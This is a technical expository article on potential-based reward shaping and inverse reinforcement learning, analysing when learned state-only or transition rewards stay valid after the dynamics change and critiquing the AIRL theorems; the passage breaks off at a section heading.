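# State-only and state-transition rewards: when a learned reward stays valid after the dynamics change

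## Reward functions, dynamics and the 1999 theorem on reward shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning computes behaviour from a given reward. A reward function assigns numbers to the states an agent passes through, or to the actions it takes there. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives as typical cases an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots and a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, neither of whom observes the reward itself.

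Behavioural cloning is an easier way to reproduce demonstrations than learning a reward. It fits a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly to the recorded actions by supervised learning and, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs no access to the environment. The main reason to learn a reward instead is that the environment may change. A copied policy relies on its actions having the same effects as when the demonstrator chose them. A reward might remain valid when those effects change, in which case optimising it again should produce a policy that suits the new environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which holds that people's decision rules shift whenever their circumstances do, so a model fitted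 to old decisions mispredicts new ones.

Whether a learned reward stays valid after the dynamics change depends on its inputs. A 1999 theorem on reward shaping is also relevant. It was originally used to guide a learning agent with extra rewards without spoiling what the agent learns.

### Decision processes and the three forms of reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics T, where T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' after the agent takes action a in state s. The dynamics are deterministic if each action in each state leads to one next state with probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a stochastic grid world in which an attempted move north, south, east or west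 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. Changing the dynamics means replacing T with another rule T' on the same states and actions, for instance by making the grid more slippery or moving a wall.

Discounting means that a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts optimally, and Q(s,a) is the same total if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The two determine each other:

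Q(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,s') + γV(s') ], with V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a),

where E averages over next states s' drawn from T(·|s,a). This is the Bellman equation. An optimal policy picks, in each state, an action with the highest Q.

Most of the theory of reward inference uses a softened version, because a strictly optimal agent reveals very little. It typically takes one action per state, so an observer learns which action was best and nothing about by how much. Cao and colleagues mention the extreme case, a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any demonstration whatever. The remedy is to have the agent maximise reward plus the entropy of its own choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Only the formula for V changes:

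V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), and the agent chooses a with probability π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ).

This is the soft-optimal policy (with the weight on entropy set to 1). Every action now has positive probability, and the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference of their Q-values, so an observer can infer from demonstrations how much better one action is than another. Econometricians derived the same formula from a model in which the agent always picks the best action, but its payoffs include a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shock follows a particular distribution, this agent chooses with exactly the soft-optimal probabilities.

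Rewards come in three forms. A state-only reward r(s) depends only on the agent's current state, as when a robot earns a point for every second at its charging station. A state-action reward r(s,a) can also depend on what the agent does, for example by penalizing the fuel an engine burst consumes. A transition reward, r(s,s') or r(s,a,s'), also depends on the next state, so it can reward an outcome, such as a ball crossing a line, separately from the attempt. The form r(s,a) includes r(s) as a special case, and r(s,a,s') includes all the others.

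As long as T stays fixed, the last form, r(s,a,s'), is redundant. Cao and colleagues note that replacing it with its average over next states gives a state-action reward with the same Q-values. But that average depends on T, so two transition rewards can have equal averages under one T and unequal averages under another. This ambiguity between successor states matters when transition rewards are reused under a different T.

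### Three senses of "invariant to dynamics"

Saying that a reward "stays valid" could mean that its values do not change when the dynamics do. A state-only reward gives the same number in state s however the agent's actions work, and a state-action reward gives the same number for the same action in that state. A transition reward also remains the same function, but the average reward for taking an action changes with T. Having unchanged values is a weak property, because any fixed table of numbers r(s,a) has it, even one that has become useless in the new environment.

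A learned reward could also be called valid after the dynamics change if it and the true reward still share an optimal policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) formalized this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a stated set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every T in the set. A reward can therefore be disentangled with respect to a few similar environments but not to a larger set.

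The phrase could also have a third meaning, that the optimal policy does not change, but this is seldom desirable. If the door of a room is moved, an agent whose goal is to leave should walk to the new location. A method that keeps sending it to the old one has failed, even though the policy is invariant.

Reusing a learned reward requires the shared optimal policy, so that is the sense that matters for deciding which rewards stay valid. A reward can satisfy the other two senses and still be wrong, as an example below shows.

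### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take very long to find its goal, but these additions can backfire. Klassen cites a 1998 bicycle simulation in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

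Their answer is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential on every step:

r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The theorem is that r̂ and r have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics. The proof is short, and a later argument depends on seeing where T enters, so it is worth going through. Take the Bellman equation for r,

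Q(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s') and take it away again. Since Φ(s') does not depend on the next action a', the part taken away can move inside the maximum:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of ( Q(s',a') − Φ(s') ) ].

Now write Q̂(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The first three terms in the bracket are r̂, so the line reads

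Q̂(s,a) = E[ r̂(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q̂(s',a') ],

which is the Bellman equation for r̂. For γ below 1 that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ is the Q-function of the shaped reward. It differs from Q by Φ(s), the same amount for every action in a given state, and therefore ranks the actions in the same order. That completes the proof.

The result also follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a whole trajectory. The +γΦ term at the end of one step cancels the −Φ term at the start of the next, and over an infinite horizon only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the state the agent started from. Because no action can affect this term, shaping shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Klassen concludes that shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. The circling cyclist would have gained nothing from potential shaping, because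 the rest of the circle would have cancelled the reward it received for moving towards the goal.

The proof holds for any dynamics T. The dynamics enter only through the average E, and the shaping term is inside that average together with the next state it depends on. Φ may even come from a particular environment. For example, one could use the value function under some old T as the potential, and the shaped reward r̂(s,a,s') would still have the same optimal policies as r under a new T'.

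Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only transformations guaranteed to preserve optimal policies in every environment. When the dynamics are known and fixed, more transformations preserve optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which is why results on reward inference often identify the reward only "up to a constant".

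### The soft-optimal version

The theorem carries over to soft-optimal agents almost word for word. The one property of the maximum that the proof used is that subtracting the same number from every entry lowers the maximum by that number. The log-sum-exp that replaces it has this property too:

log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a) − Φ(s) ) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

So Q̂ = Q − Φ and V̂ = V − Φ, as before. The soft-optimal policy depends only on the advantage, Q − V, in which Φ cancels, so each action has the same probability under both rewards. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* derive the same fact about the advantage for ordinary optimal policies over a finite horizon, with potentials that may vary over time.

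The soft version is stricter in one respect, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant can change the agent's behaviour. Doubling a reward doesn't change the choices of a strictly optimal agent, as in the 1999 setting, but it doubles the differences between Q-values, so a soft-optimal agent favours the higher-valued actions more strongly.

### Absorbed shaping: when the potential loses its next state

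Suppose now that the learned reward has no slot for s'. Inverse reinforcement learning methods often work with r(s,a), and under one fixed T nothing stops such a reward from containing shaping. It only has to contain the average of the shaping in place of the shaping itself:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s), with the sum over next states s'.

We call this absorbed shaping. Under T, it gives the same Q-values as ordinary potential shaping, and therefore the same policy. But the next-state term is now a fixed number for each pair (s,a), so if the dynamics change, it still reflects where action a led under T.

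A small example with three states, a start, x and y, shows the damage. At the start, action a leads to x and action b leads to y. In x and y, both actions leave the agent where it is. The true reward is state-only, 1 per step in x and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The state values, which also serve as the potential, are then Φ(x) = 10, Φ(y) = 0 and Φ(start) = 9. Klassen explains that this potential is the ideal guide for a learner, because it makes the shaped value of every state zero and leaves nothing to work out about the future. The absorbed reward for a at the start is 0 + 0.9·10 − 9 = 0, and for b it is 0 + 0.9·0 − 9 = −9. In x it is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and in y it is 0.

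Now let T' swap the effects of the two actions at the start, so that a leads to y and b leads to x. The Q-values at the start are as follows.

| Reward | Under T: Q for a, Q for b | Under T': Q for a, Q for b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward r(s) | 9, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Shaped reward with s' as an input | 0, −9 | −9, 0 |
| Absorbed shaping, r̂(s,a) | 0, −9 | 0, −9 |

Under T, all three rewards favour a by a margin of 9. A soft-optimal agent picks a with probability 0.9999 in each case, and no amount of demonstration data from that environment could distinguish the rewards. Under T', the true reward and the properly shaped reward switch to favouring b. The absorbed reward still favours a, so an agent optimising it goes to y, where it earns no true reward.

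The size of the error depends on the difference in potential, D = Φ(x) − Φ(y). After the exchange, the absorbed reward favours b by 9 − 1.8D, while the true reward favours it by 9, so a strictly optimal agent still chooses correctly when D is below 5. With D = 2 the margin is 5.4, and a soft-optimal agent picks b with probability 0.9955, compared with 0.9999 under the true reward. Mild shaping of this kind can therefore pass a test that checks only the best action but fail one that compares the whole policy.

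The general rule comes from comparing r̂ with what correct shaping would have been under the new dynamics. Absorbed shaping from T equals correct shaping under T' plus a leftover,

γ Σ [ T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a) ] Φ(s').

By the theorem, the correct part leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any change of policy comes from the leftover. The leftover is zero if the change of dynamics only moves probability between states of equal potential, and in particular if Φ is constant. Fu and colleagues make the same point for deterministic dynamics, observing that the reward is no longer a shaped version of r once T'(s,a) differs from T(s,a). They state this for Φ ≠ 0, but strictly Φ must not be constant, and the change of dynamics must alter the potential of the next state for some state and action.

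One might hope that absorbed shaping is an unlucky accident that a good method would avoid. For unrestricted state-action rewards it is the normal condition. Cao and colleagues proved that for a fixed T and γ, any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s').

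The function v is free, and changing it changes the reward only by absorbed shaping. Kang, who traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on discrete choice, states that two state-action rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under T if and only if they differ by absorbed shaping for that T. A count of unknowns agrees with this. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one potential per state.

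Setting v to zero gives the reward log π(a|s), which is the demonstrator's policy written as a reward. In the example it assigns almost exactly 0 to a and −9 to b at the start, the same figures as the absorbed reward. Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the soft value log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s)) is zero in every state. Future states therefore don't affect the choice of action, and the soft-optimal policy is π under every T. This makes the reward useless as a description of what the demonstrator wanted in a new environment, since an agent that optimises it only imitates the demonstrator. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot take this form unless the policy gives every action in a state the same probability. The 2017 argument by Fu and colleagues for state-only rewards starts from this observation.

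### Rewards paid on arrival and on departure

A "state-only" reward can be timed in two ways. The agent can receive a state's reward when it acts there, written r(s), or when it arrives there, written ρ(s'). The second is formally a transition reward that ignores s and a. Transition rewards and state-only rewards behave differently in much of the theory, so the timing might matter.

It does not, up to a factor of γ. Take the potential Φ = ρ/γ. The shaping term is then γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = ρ(s') − ρ(s)/γ, and rearranging gives

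ρ(s') = ρ(s)/γ + [ γΦ(s') − Φ(s) ].

A reward ρ on arrival is thus a reward ρ/γ on departure plus potential shaping, so by the 1999 theorem the two have the same optimal and soft-optimal policies under all dynamics. Their returns count the same visits, except that the departure return also includes the starting state, which no action can change. Dividing by γ compensates for the departure reward coming one step later.

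In the three-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an arrival reward of 1 for x makes action a worth 10, of which 1 comes immediately and 9 comes later. A departure reward of 1/0.9 makes x worth 11.11 and the action worth 0.9 times that, which is again 10. If the departure reward is 1 instead of 1/0.9, the action is worth only 9. A strictly optimal agent would still make the same choice, but a soft-optimal agent would favour the best action slightly less strongly.

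The equivalence holds only while s' remains an input. A state-action table that stores an arrival reward by averaging ρ(s') under T has the same defect as absorbed shaping. After the exchange of actions, the table still assigns 1 to a, which now leads to y, so the margin in favour of b is 8 instead of 10.

### The discount factor and terminal states

The theorem requires the shaping term to use the same γ as the agent's planning, a condition that is easy to overlook when a reward moves between environments. If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent plans with γ₂, the agent receives an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') at every step, on arrival in s'. In the example, let Φ(x) be 20 and the other potentials 0, with shaping at 0.9. Entering x then pays 18, and each step spent there pays 1 + 18 − 20 = −1. An agent with γ = 0.9 correctly values the move to x at 18 − 9 = 9. An agent with γ = 0.99 values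 it at 18 − 99 = −81 and goes to y, although x is better for both agents under the true reward.

In episodic tasks, shaping can change which action is best, because no later step cancels the potential of the final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that shaping changes the return of an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on the agent's actions, which influence where the episode stops. In his example, one action leads to a terminal state with reward 0 and potential 1000, and another to a terminal state with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ instead of 0 with 100, so it prefers the worse action for every γ above 10/99. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, whether at a goal or at a time limit. A state where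 one episode happens to stop can keep its ordinary potential in others. By Klassen's account, Ng and colleagues' theorem similarly requires, when there is no discounting, that every policy eventually reach an absorbing state that yields no further reward, and that the potential there be zero.

Two of the equivalences above can fail for the same reason. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is optimal if the agent can control the episode's length, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. The potential that would account for the constant is not zero at the end of the episode. A reward for arriving at a goal has no equivalent departure reward if the episode stops on arrival, because the agent never acts in the goal state and so never receives ρ/γ. Letting the goal last one step, followed by a final state with zero reward and zero potential, restores this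 second equivalence.

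## 2017: the argument that a transferable reward must depend on the state alone

Fu and colleagues found that the simplest version of their 2017 method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns the reward log π(a|s), which only makes an agent imitate the demonstrator. They responded with an argument for state-only rewards, based on a change to the method, a condition on the training environment and three theorems. Theorems 5.1 and C.1 give circumstances in which a learned state-only reward transfers to any dynamics. In Theorem 5.2, they claim that no other kind of reward does.

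### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL adapts generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample comes from real data. In AIRL the real data are the demonstrator's transitions, and the generator is a policy π acting in the same environment. Training repeats three steps: run π to collect transitions, fit D by logistic regression to separate them from the demonstrations, and improve π by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from D.

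An earlier method, Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but it yields only a policy. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which is useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues instead give the discriminator a fixed form from which a reward can be read off:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

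Here f is the function to be learned, and π(a|s) is the known probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Finn and colleagues had proposed the same form for whole trajectories in 2016, but it learned very poorly in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of its estimates, so they apply the form to single steps instead.

The form matches the best possible classifier. Suppose the demonstrator, with policy π_E, and the policy π visit a state s equally often. A step with action a then comes from the demonstrator with probability π_E(a|s) / ( π_E(a|s) + π(a|s) ), so the best choice of exp f is π_E(a|s). If the two visit s at different rates, the best f also includes the logarithm of the ratio of those rates, which goes to zero as the policy approaches the demonstrator's.

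The policy's reward is the discriminator's log-odds:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so this step maximises f plus entropy, which is the soft-optimal problem with f as the reward. For example, if the demonstrator takes action a in some state 90% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for a and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for the alternative b. The policy receives a reward of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for a and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for b, so it learns to take a more often. When the policy takes a 90% of the time, both rewards are zero.

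At that point D equals 1/2 for every state and action, which requires exp f = π. Since π is now the demonstrator's policy,

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where Q and V are the soft values of the true reward. AIRL's optimum is therefore the soft advantage. Fu and colleagues call this a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by how the demonstrator would have acted in the training environment. Kang notes that it also contains no new information, since anyone with enough demonstrations could estimate log π_E by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action.

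Training is also not guaranteed to reach the optimum, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The primer proves the AIRL results again with their assumptions marked. It shows that the discriminator's updates follow the gradient of maximum-likelihood reward inference, but only without discounting, under deterministic dynamics, and when f is already the advantage of some reward. The theorems below all assume that training has reached the optimum.

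### Why the shaping term does not isolate the reward by itself

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to build potential shaping into f. They replace the single function by two,

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s),

and put f(s,a,s') into the discriminator. The function g is meant to become the reward, and h the potential that accounts for the rest of the advantage. In their continuous control experiments g is a linear function and h a small neural network. After training, they discard h and optimise g in the new environment.

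The form leaves open how much of the advantage goes into h, which is as free as the function v was in the earlier formula for state-action rewards. Under deterministic dynamics, write T(s,a) for the one state that follows s and a. As Kang shows, any h can be paired with

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s)

to give f = log π_E exactly, so there are infinitely many optimal splits.

One family of splits shows how much can go wrong. Let the true reward be r(s), and set h equal to c times the true soft value V, for some number c. Because log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s) under deterministic dynamics, the formula for g becomes

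g(s,a) = (1 − c) log π_E(a|s) + c r(s).

The reward g is pure imitation at c = 0, the true reward at c = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. In the earlier example with a start state and two destinations, x and y, an agent with this reward favours the correct action after the two actions' effects are swapped only if c is above one half.

Fu and colleagues therefore keep imitation out of g by restricting it to a function of the state, which gives f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). As the primer explains, f must still vary with the action or the next state to equal the advantage, and h(s') provides that variation.

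### Disentangled rewards and the decomposability condition

A disentangled reward, as defined earlier, shares its optimal policy with the true reward under every T in a stated set. For soft-optimal policies this can be written as a condition on Q-values. Let Q belong to the true reward r and Q' to the learned reward r'. The two policies agree under T exactly when the Q-values differ by the same amount for every action in a state:

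Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ψ(s),

where ψ can be any function of the state.

Theorems 5.1 and C.1 also require the training environment to satisfy the decomposability condition, which is that all its states are linked to each other. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to both in a single step, by the same action or by different ones. Two states are also linked if a chain of direct links connects them.

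States can reach each other without being linked, as the primer's examples show. In an environment with two states that always alternate, each state can reach the other, but neither leads to both in one step. On a chessboard-coloured grid where the agent must always move to an adjacent cell, every move changes the cell's colour, so links connect only cells of the same colour. Adding a "stay" action links all the states in both environments.

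A state-only reward can be badly wrong when the condition fails. On the chessboard grid with γ = 0.9, suppose we add 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 10 from the reward of every black cell. An agent that starts on white collects an extra 9, then −10 discounted to −9, and the two cancel. This repeats forever on every route, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. But in a new environment where the agent can stand still, it could wait on a white cell and collect 9 extra at every step. Cao and colleagues describe the general construction, which works whenever there are two sets of states, not both containing every state, such that the agent is in the second set at the next step exactly when it is in the first set now.

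The condition also fails when no state leads to a given state, as with the start state in the earlier example. The potential h(start) enters f only through the difference g(start) − h(start), so adding 100 to both g(start) and h(start) leaves the discriminator unchanged. This is harmless until the dynamics allow a return to the start, when an agent that optimises g would keep going back for the extra 100. Kang therefore also requires that every state be a possible successor of some state.

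It is hard to tell how often real tasks meet the condition. Fu and colleagues say that all their experimental environments do, and that any environment where every state can reach every other will meet it once self-transitions are added. The primer could not determine whether standard benchmarks meet it, including the simulated robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for some of the AIRL experiments.

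### Lemma B.1: separating current-state and next-state terms

Both positive theorems use the condition through one lemma. Suppose that four functions of the state satisfy

a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s')

for every transition from s to s' that can occur. If the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, then a and c differ by a constant, and so do b and d.

Fu and colleagues state the equation "for all s, s'", but this must mean only possible transitions. If the equation held for every pair of states, one could fix s' and conclude that a − c is constant without any condition on the dynamics. The primer states the restriction explicitly.

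To prove the lemma, collect the current-state terms on one side:

a(s) − c(s) = d(s') − b(s').

(The right-hand side has the opposite sign in the 2017 proof, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The left side doesn't involve s', so d − b must take the same value at every successor of s. One-step linked states share a predecessor, so d − b is equal at both. Chains of these links extend the equality to all states, so d − b is a constant k. Every state has at least one successor, so a − c also equals k at every state.

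The lemma does not require deterministic dynamics. If an action has several possible successor states, the equation holds for each of them by assumption, so the proof is unchanged. Stochastic dynamics make it difficult to obtain such an equation, and this problem arises separately in Theorem 5.1 and Theorem C.1.

### Theorem 5.1: when two state-only rewards explain the same policy

Theorem 5.1 applies to any method of inverse reinforcement learning, including AIRL. Suppose the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, the training dynamics T satisfy the decomposability condition, and the method finds a state-only reward r'(s) with the same optimal policy under T. Then, according to the theorem, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

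The proof tries to show that r' equals r plus a constant. It begins with the soft Bellman equation for the true reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[ V(s') ].

By assumption Q'(s,a) is Q(s,a) − ψ(s), so the soft value V' under r' is V − ψ. The rearrangement used to prove the 1999 theorem, with ψ as the potential, then gives

Q'(s,a) = r(s) + γE[ ψ(s') ] − ψ(s) + γE[ V'(s') ].

But r' has a Bellman equation of its own, Q'(s,a) = r'(s) + γE[ V'(s') ]. Comparing the two yields

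r'(s) = r(s) + γE[ ψ(s') ] − ψ(s), for every action a.

All of this holds for stochastic dynamics. The average E[ψ(s')] is the only term in the equation that could vary with the action, so it must be the same for every action available in s.

The 2017 proof next uses determinism to show that all successors of s must have the same potential ψ. If each action has exactly one successor, the average of ψ over successors is ψ at that successor, so equal averages mean equal potentials. The chains of links then make ψ a constant k, and r' = r − (1 − γ)k. If an action can have several successors, equal averages are a much weaker constraint. For example, let action a lead to x or y with equal probability and action b lead to z. The potentials ψ(x) = 1, ψ(y) = −1 and ψ(z) = 0 give both actions an average of zero, so the potentials can differ even though all three states are linked.

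The statement of Theorem 5.1 doesn't mention determinism, and the theorem is false as written. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment with one action, where every transition is possible. All states are linked, yet the policy gives no information about the reward. This disproves the claim that r' equals r plus a constant, but not the theorem itself, because an agent with one action has the same policy under all rewards and all dynamics. Adding a second action with the same effects as the first produces a full counterexample. A soft-optimal agent then picks each action half the time whatever the reward, so even r' = −r gives the same policy as r under the training dynamics. Under new dynamics where the two actions have different effects, an agent optimising −r seeks out the worst states. Deterministic dynamics exclude this case, because two actions with the same single successor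 create no link between different states.

The primer's version of the theorem has "deterministic" in bold. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that the condition can hold while AIRL fails to recover the reward, and proposes a rank condition instead. Cao and colleagues had already worked out in 2021 what conditions are needed when the dynamics are stochastic.

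The constant in the conclusion can still matter in episodic tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues, cited in the primer, observed this in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. AIRL's training data leave out what happens after an episode ends, so the method cannot learn a reward for that final state to offset the constant.

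### Theorem C.1: what AIRL recovers

Theorem C.1 applies the lemma to AIRL. It assumes a true reward r(s), the form f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), the decomposability condition and, explicitly, deterministic dynamics. If training reaches the optimal f, then g equals r and h equals the soft value V, each up to a constant.

The first line of the proof is the earlier result that the optimal f is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). The second line expands Q:

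f(s,a,s') = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

This line needs determinism. In general Q(s,a) is r(s) + γE[V(s')], with an average over next states, and the average can be replaced by V(s') only if s and a fix the next state. Substituting the form of f on the left gives, for every possible transition,

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Lemma B.1 now applies with g − h and r − V as the current-state terms and γh and γV as the next-state terms. So h − V and (g − h) − (r − V) are both constant. Kang shows that if h exceeds V by c, then g exceeds r by (1 − γ)c.

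Under stochastic dynamics, no choice of g and h can make the second line hold. Suppose action a leads from s to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, while action b has the reverse probabilities. With V(x) = 10, V(y) = 0 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values differ by 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4, and so do the advantages. But both actions can lead from s to x, and f has only one value for that transition because g and h don't depend on the action. So f cannot equal both advantages. The primer makes this point in general terms.

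Fu and colleagues suggest treating AIRL's f in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The average of r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) over next states is the advantage, but the optimal discriminator must equal 1/2 on every transition, so f has to match the advantage on each one, not just on average. With stochastic dynamics, f may be unable to do this. Kang adds that even a method that matched the averages would not necessarily recover the reward, because different potentials can have equal averages, which is the gap in Theorem 5.1.

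### Theorem 5.2: must a fully transferable reward be state-only?

The claim that a transferable reward must depend on the state alone comes from the last theorem. Under this theorem, if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled for all dynamics, then it is a function of the state only. Fu and colleagues set out to prove this by showing that a reward that can depend on a or s' must fail under some dynamics, and they give an example with three states, S, A and B.

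From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the agent can only return to S. The true reward is state-only, with +1 for each step from A, −1 for each step from B and 0 for each step from S. There is no discounting. The best policy alternates between S and A, which earns +1 per loop.

Moving each reward one step earlier, from leaving A or B to choosing the action that leads there, gives a new reward r' with r'(S,a) = +1, r'(S,b) = −1 and 0 for the return steps. This is the true reward plus shaping with potentials 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, so the best policy in training is unchanged. If the dynamics then change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, r'(S,a) is still +1, so an agent optimising r' keeps choosing a. It now visits B on every loop and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

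The outcome depends on what the rewards +1 and −1 are assigned to. If +1 is assigned to the transition from S to A and −1 to the transition from S to B, the rewards for reaching A and B from S stay the same when the actions that lead there change.

| Reward optimised | Best action at S in training | Best action at S after the exchange | True reward per loop after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r(s) | a | b | +1 |
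| r'(s,a): +1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b | a | a | −1 |
| r'(s,s'): +1 for S to A, −1 for S to B | a | b | +1 |

The reward in the last row depends on the next state, so it is not state-only. But it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping with s' as an input, so by the 1999 theorem the two have the same optimal policy under all dynamics. Theorem 5.2 is therefore false for rewards that take the next state as an input, which its notation r'(s,a,s') includes.

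AIRL itself provides another counterexample. When Theorem C.1 holds, the trained f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) is the true reward plus potential shaping and a constant. Optimising f in a new environment would give the same policy as optimising g alone, provided that f is recomputed from the next state the agent reaches there. If f is instead stored as a table of state-action pairs, it is log π_E, and optimising it only imitates the expert. The two versions agree on every transition in training but differ when an action leads to a different state than it did in training.

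The proof has a gap as well. One example of an action-dependent reward that fails doesn't show that all of them do. For state-action rewards the conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a short argument covers transition rewards too. Let F be the learned reward minus the true one, and assume at least two actions in each state and γ below 1. The steps in the proof of Theorem 5.1 that precede the use of determinism work for any form of reward. Under deterministic dynamics with a shared soft-optimal policy they give

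F(s,a,s') = γψ(s') − ψ(s)

on every possible transition, where ψ may depend on the dynamics. In a state where some action leaves the agent in place, this reads F(s,a,s) = −(1 − γ)ψ(s), so F alone determines ψ(s). Call that value Φ(s). It is the same for every such action, as dynamics in which all actions stay put show. Now choose dynamics in which action a leads from s to another state w, the other actions stay in s, and every action in w stays there. Then ψ equals Φ in both states, and F(s,a,w) = γΦ(w) − Φ(s). Since s, a and w were arbitrary, the learned reward is the true reward plus potential shaping.

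If the learned reward has no input for the next state, F cannot vary with w, so Φ must be constant and the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant. A state-only true reward therefore requires a state-only learned reward, which is the conclusion of Theorem 5.2. But if the demonstrator's true reward also depends on the action, for example by penalizing fuel use, the learned reward must depend on the action too. Fu and colleagues say in their appendix that they consider only true rewards that depend on the state alone, but they leave this restriction out of the theorem.

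The broader claim has nonetheless spread. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a method for learning rewards by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, restates Theorems 5.1 and 5.2, including the claim that a reward r'(s,a,s') disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. It refers the reader to Fu and colleagues for both proofs.

Even though Theorem 5.2 fails, an unrestricted r'(s,a,s') can still be unsafe to learn from one environment. In the three-state example, action a never leads to B during training, so the demonstrations don't constrain r'(S,a,B). A flexible model could assign it +1, because a was the rewarded action, or −1, because B was the penalised destination. Both values fit the demonstrations equally well, but only −1 sends the agent to A after the exchange.

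## 2017 to 2022: transfer experiments with state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues tested the case for state-only rewards by learning rewards in one environment and optimising them in another where actions have different effects. They used small random decision processes, a maze whose wall they moved, and a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with two of its legs disabled. Each time they also learned a reward that depends on the action, to measure the effect of restricting the reward to states.

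### AIRL's transfer tests

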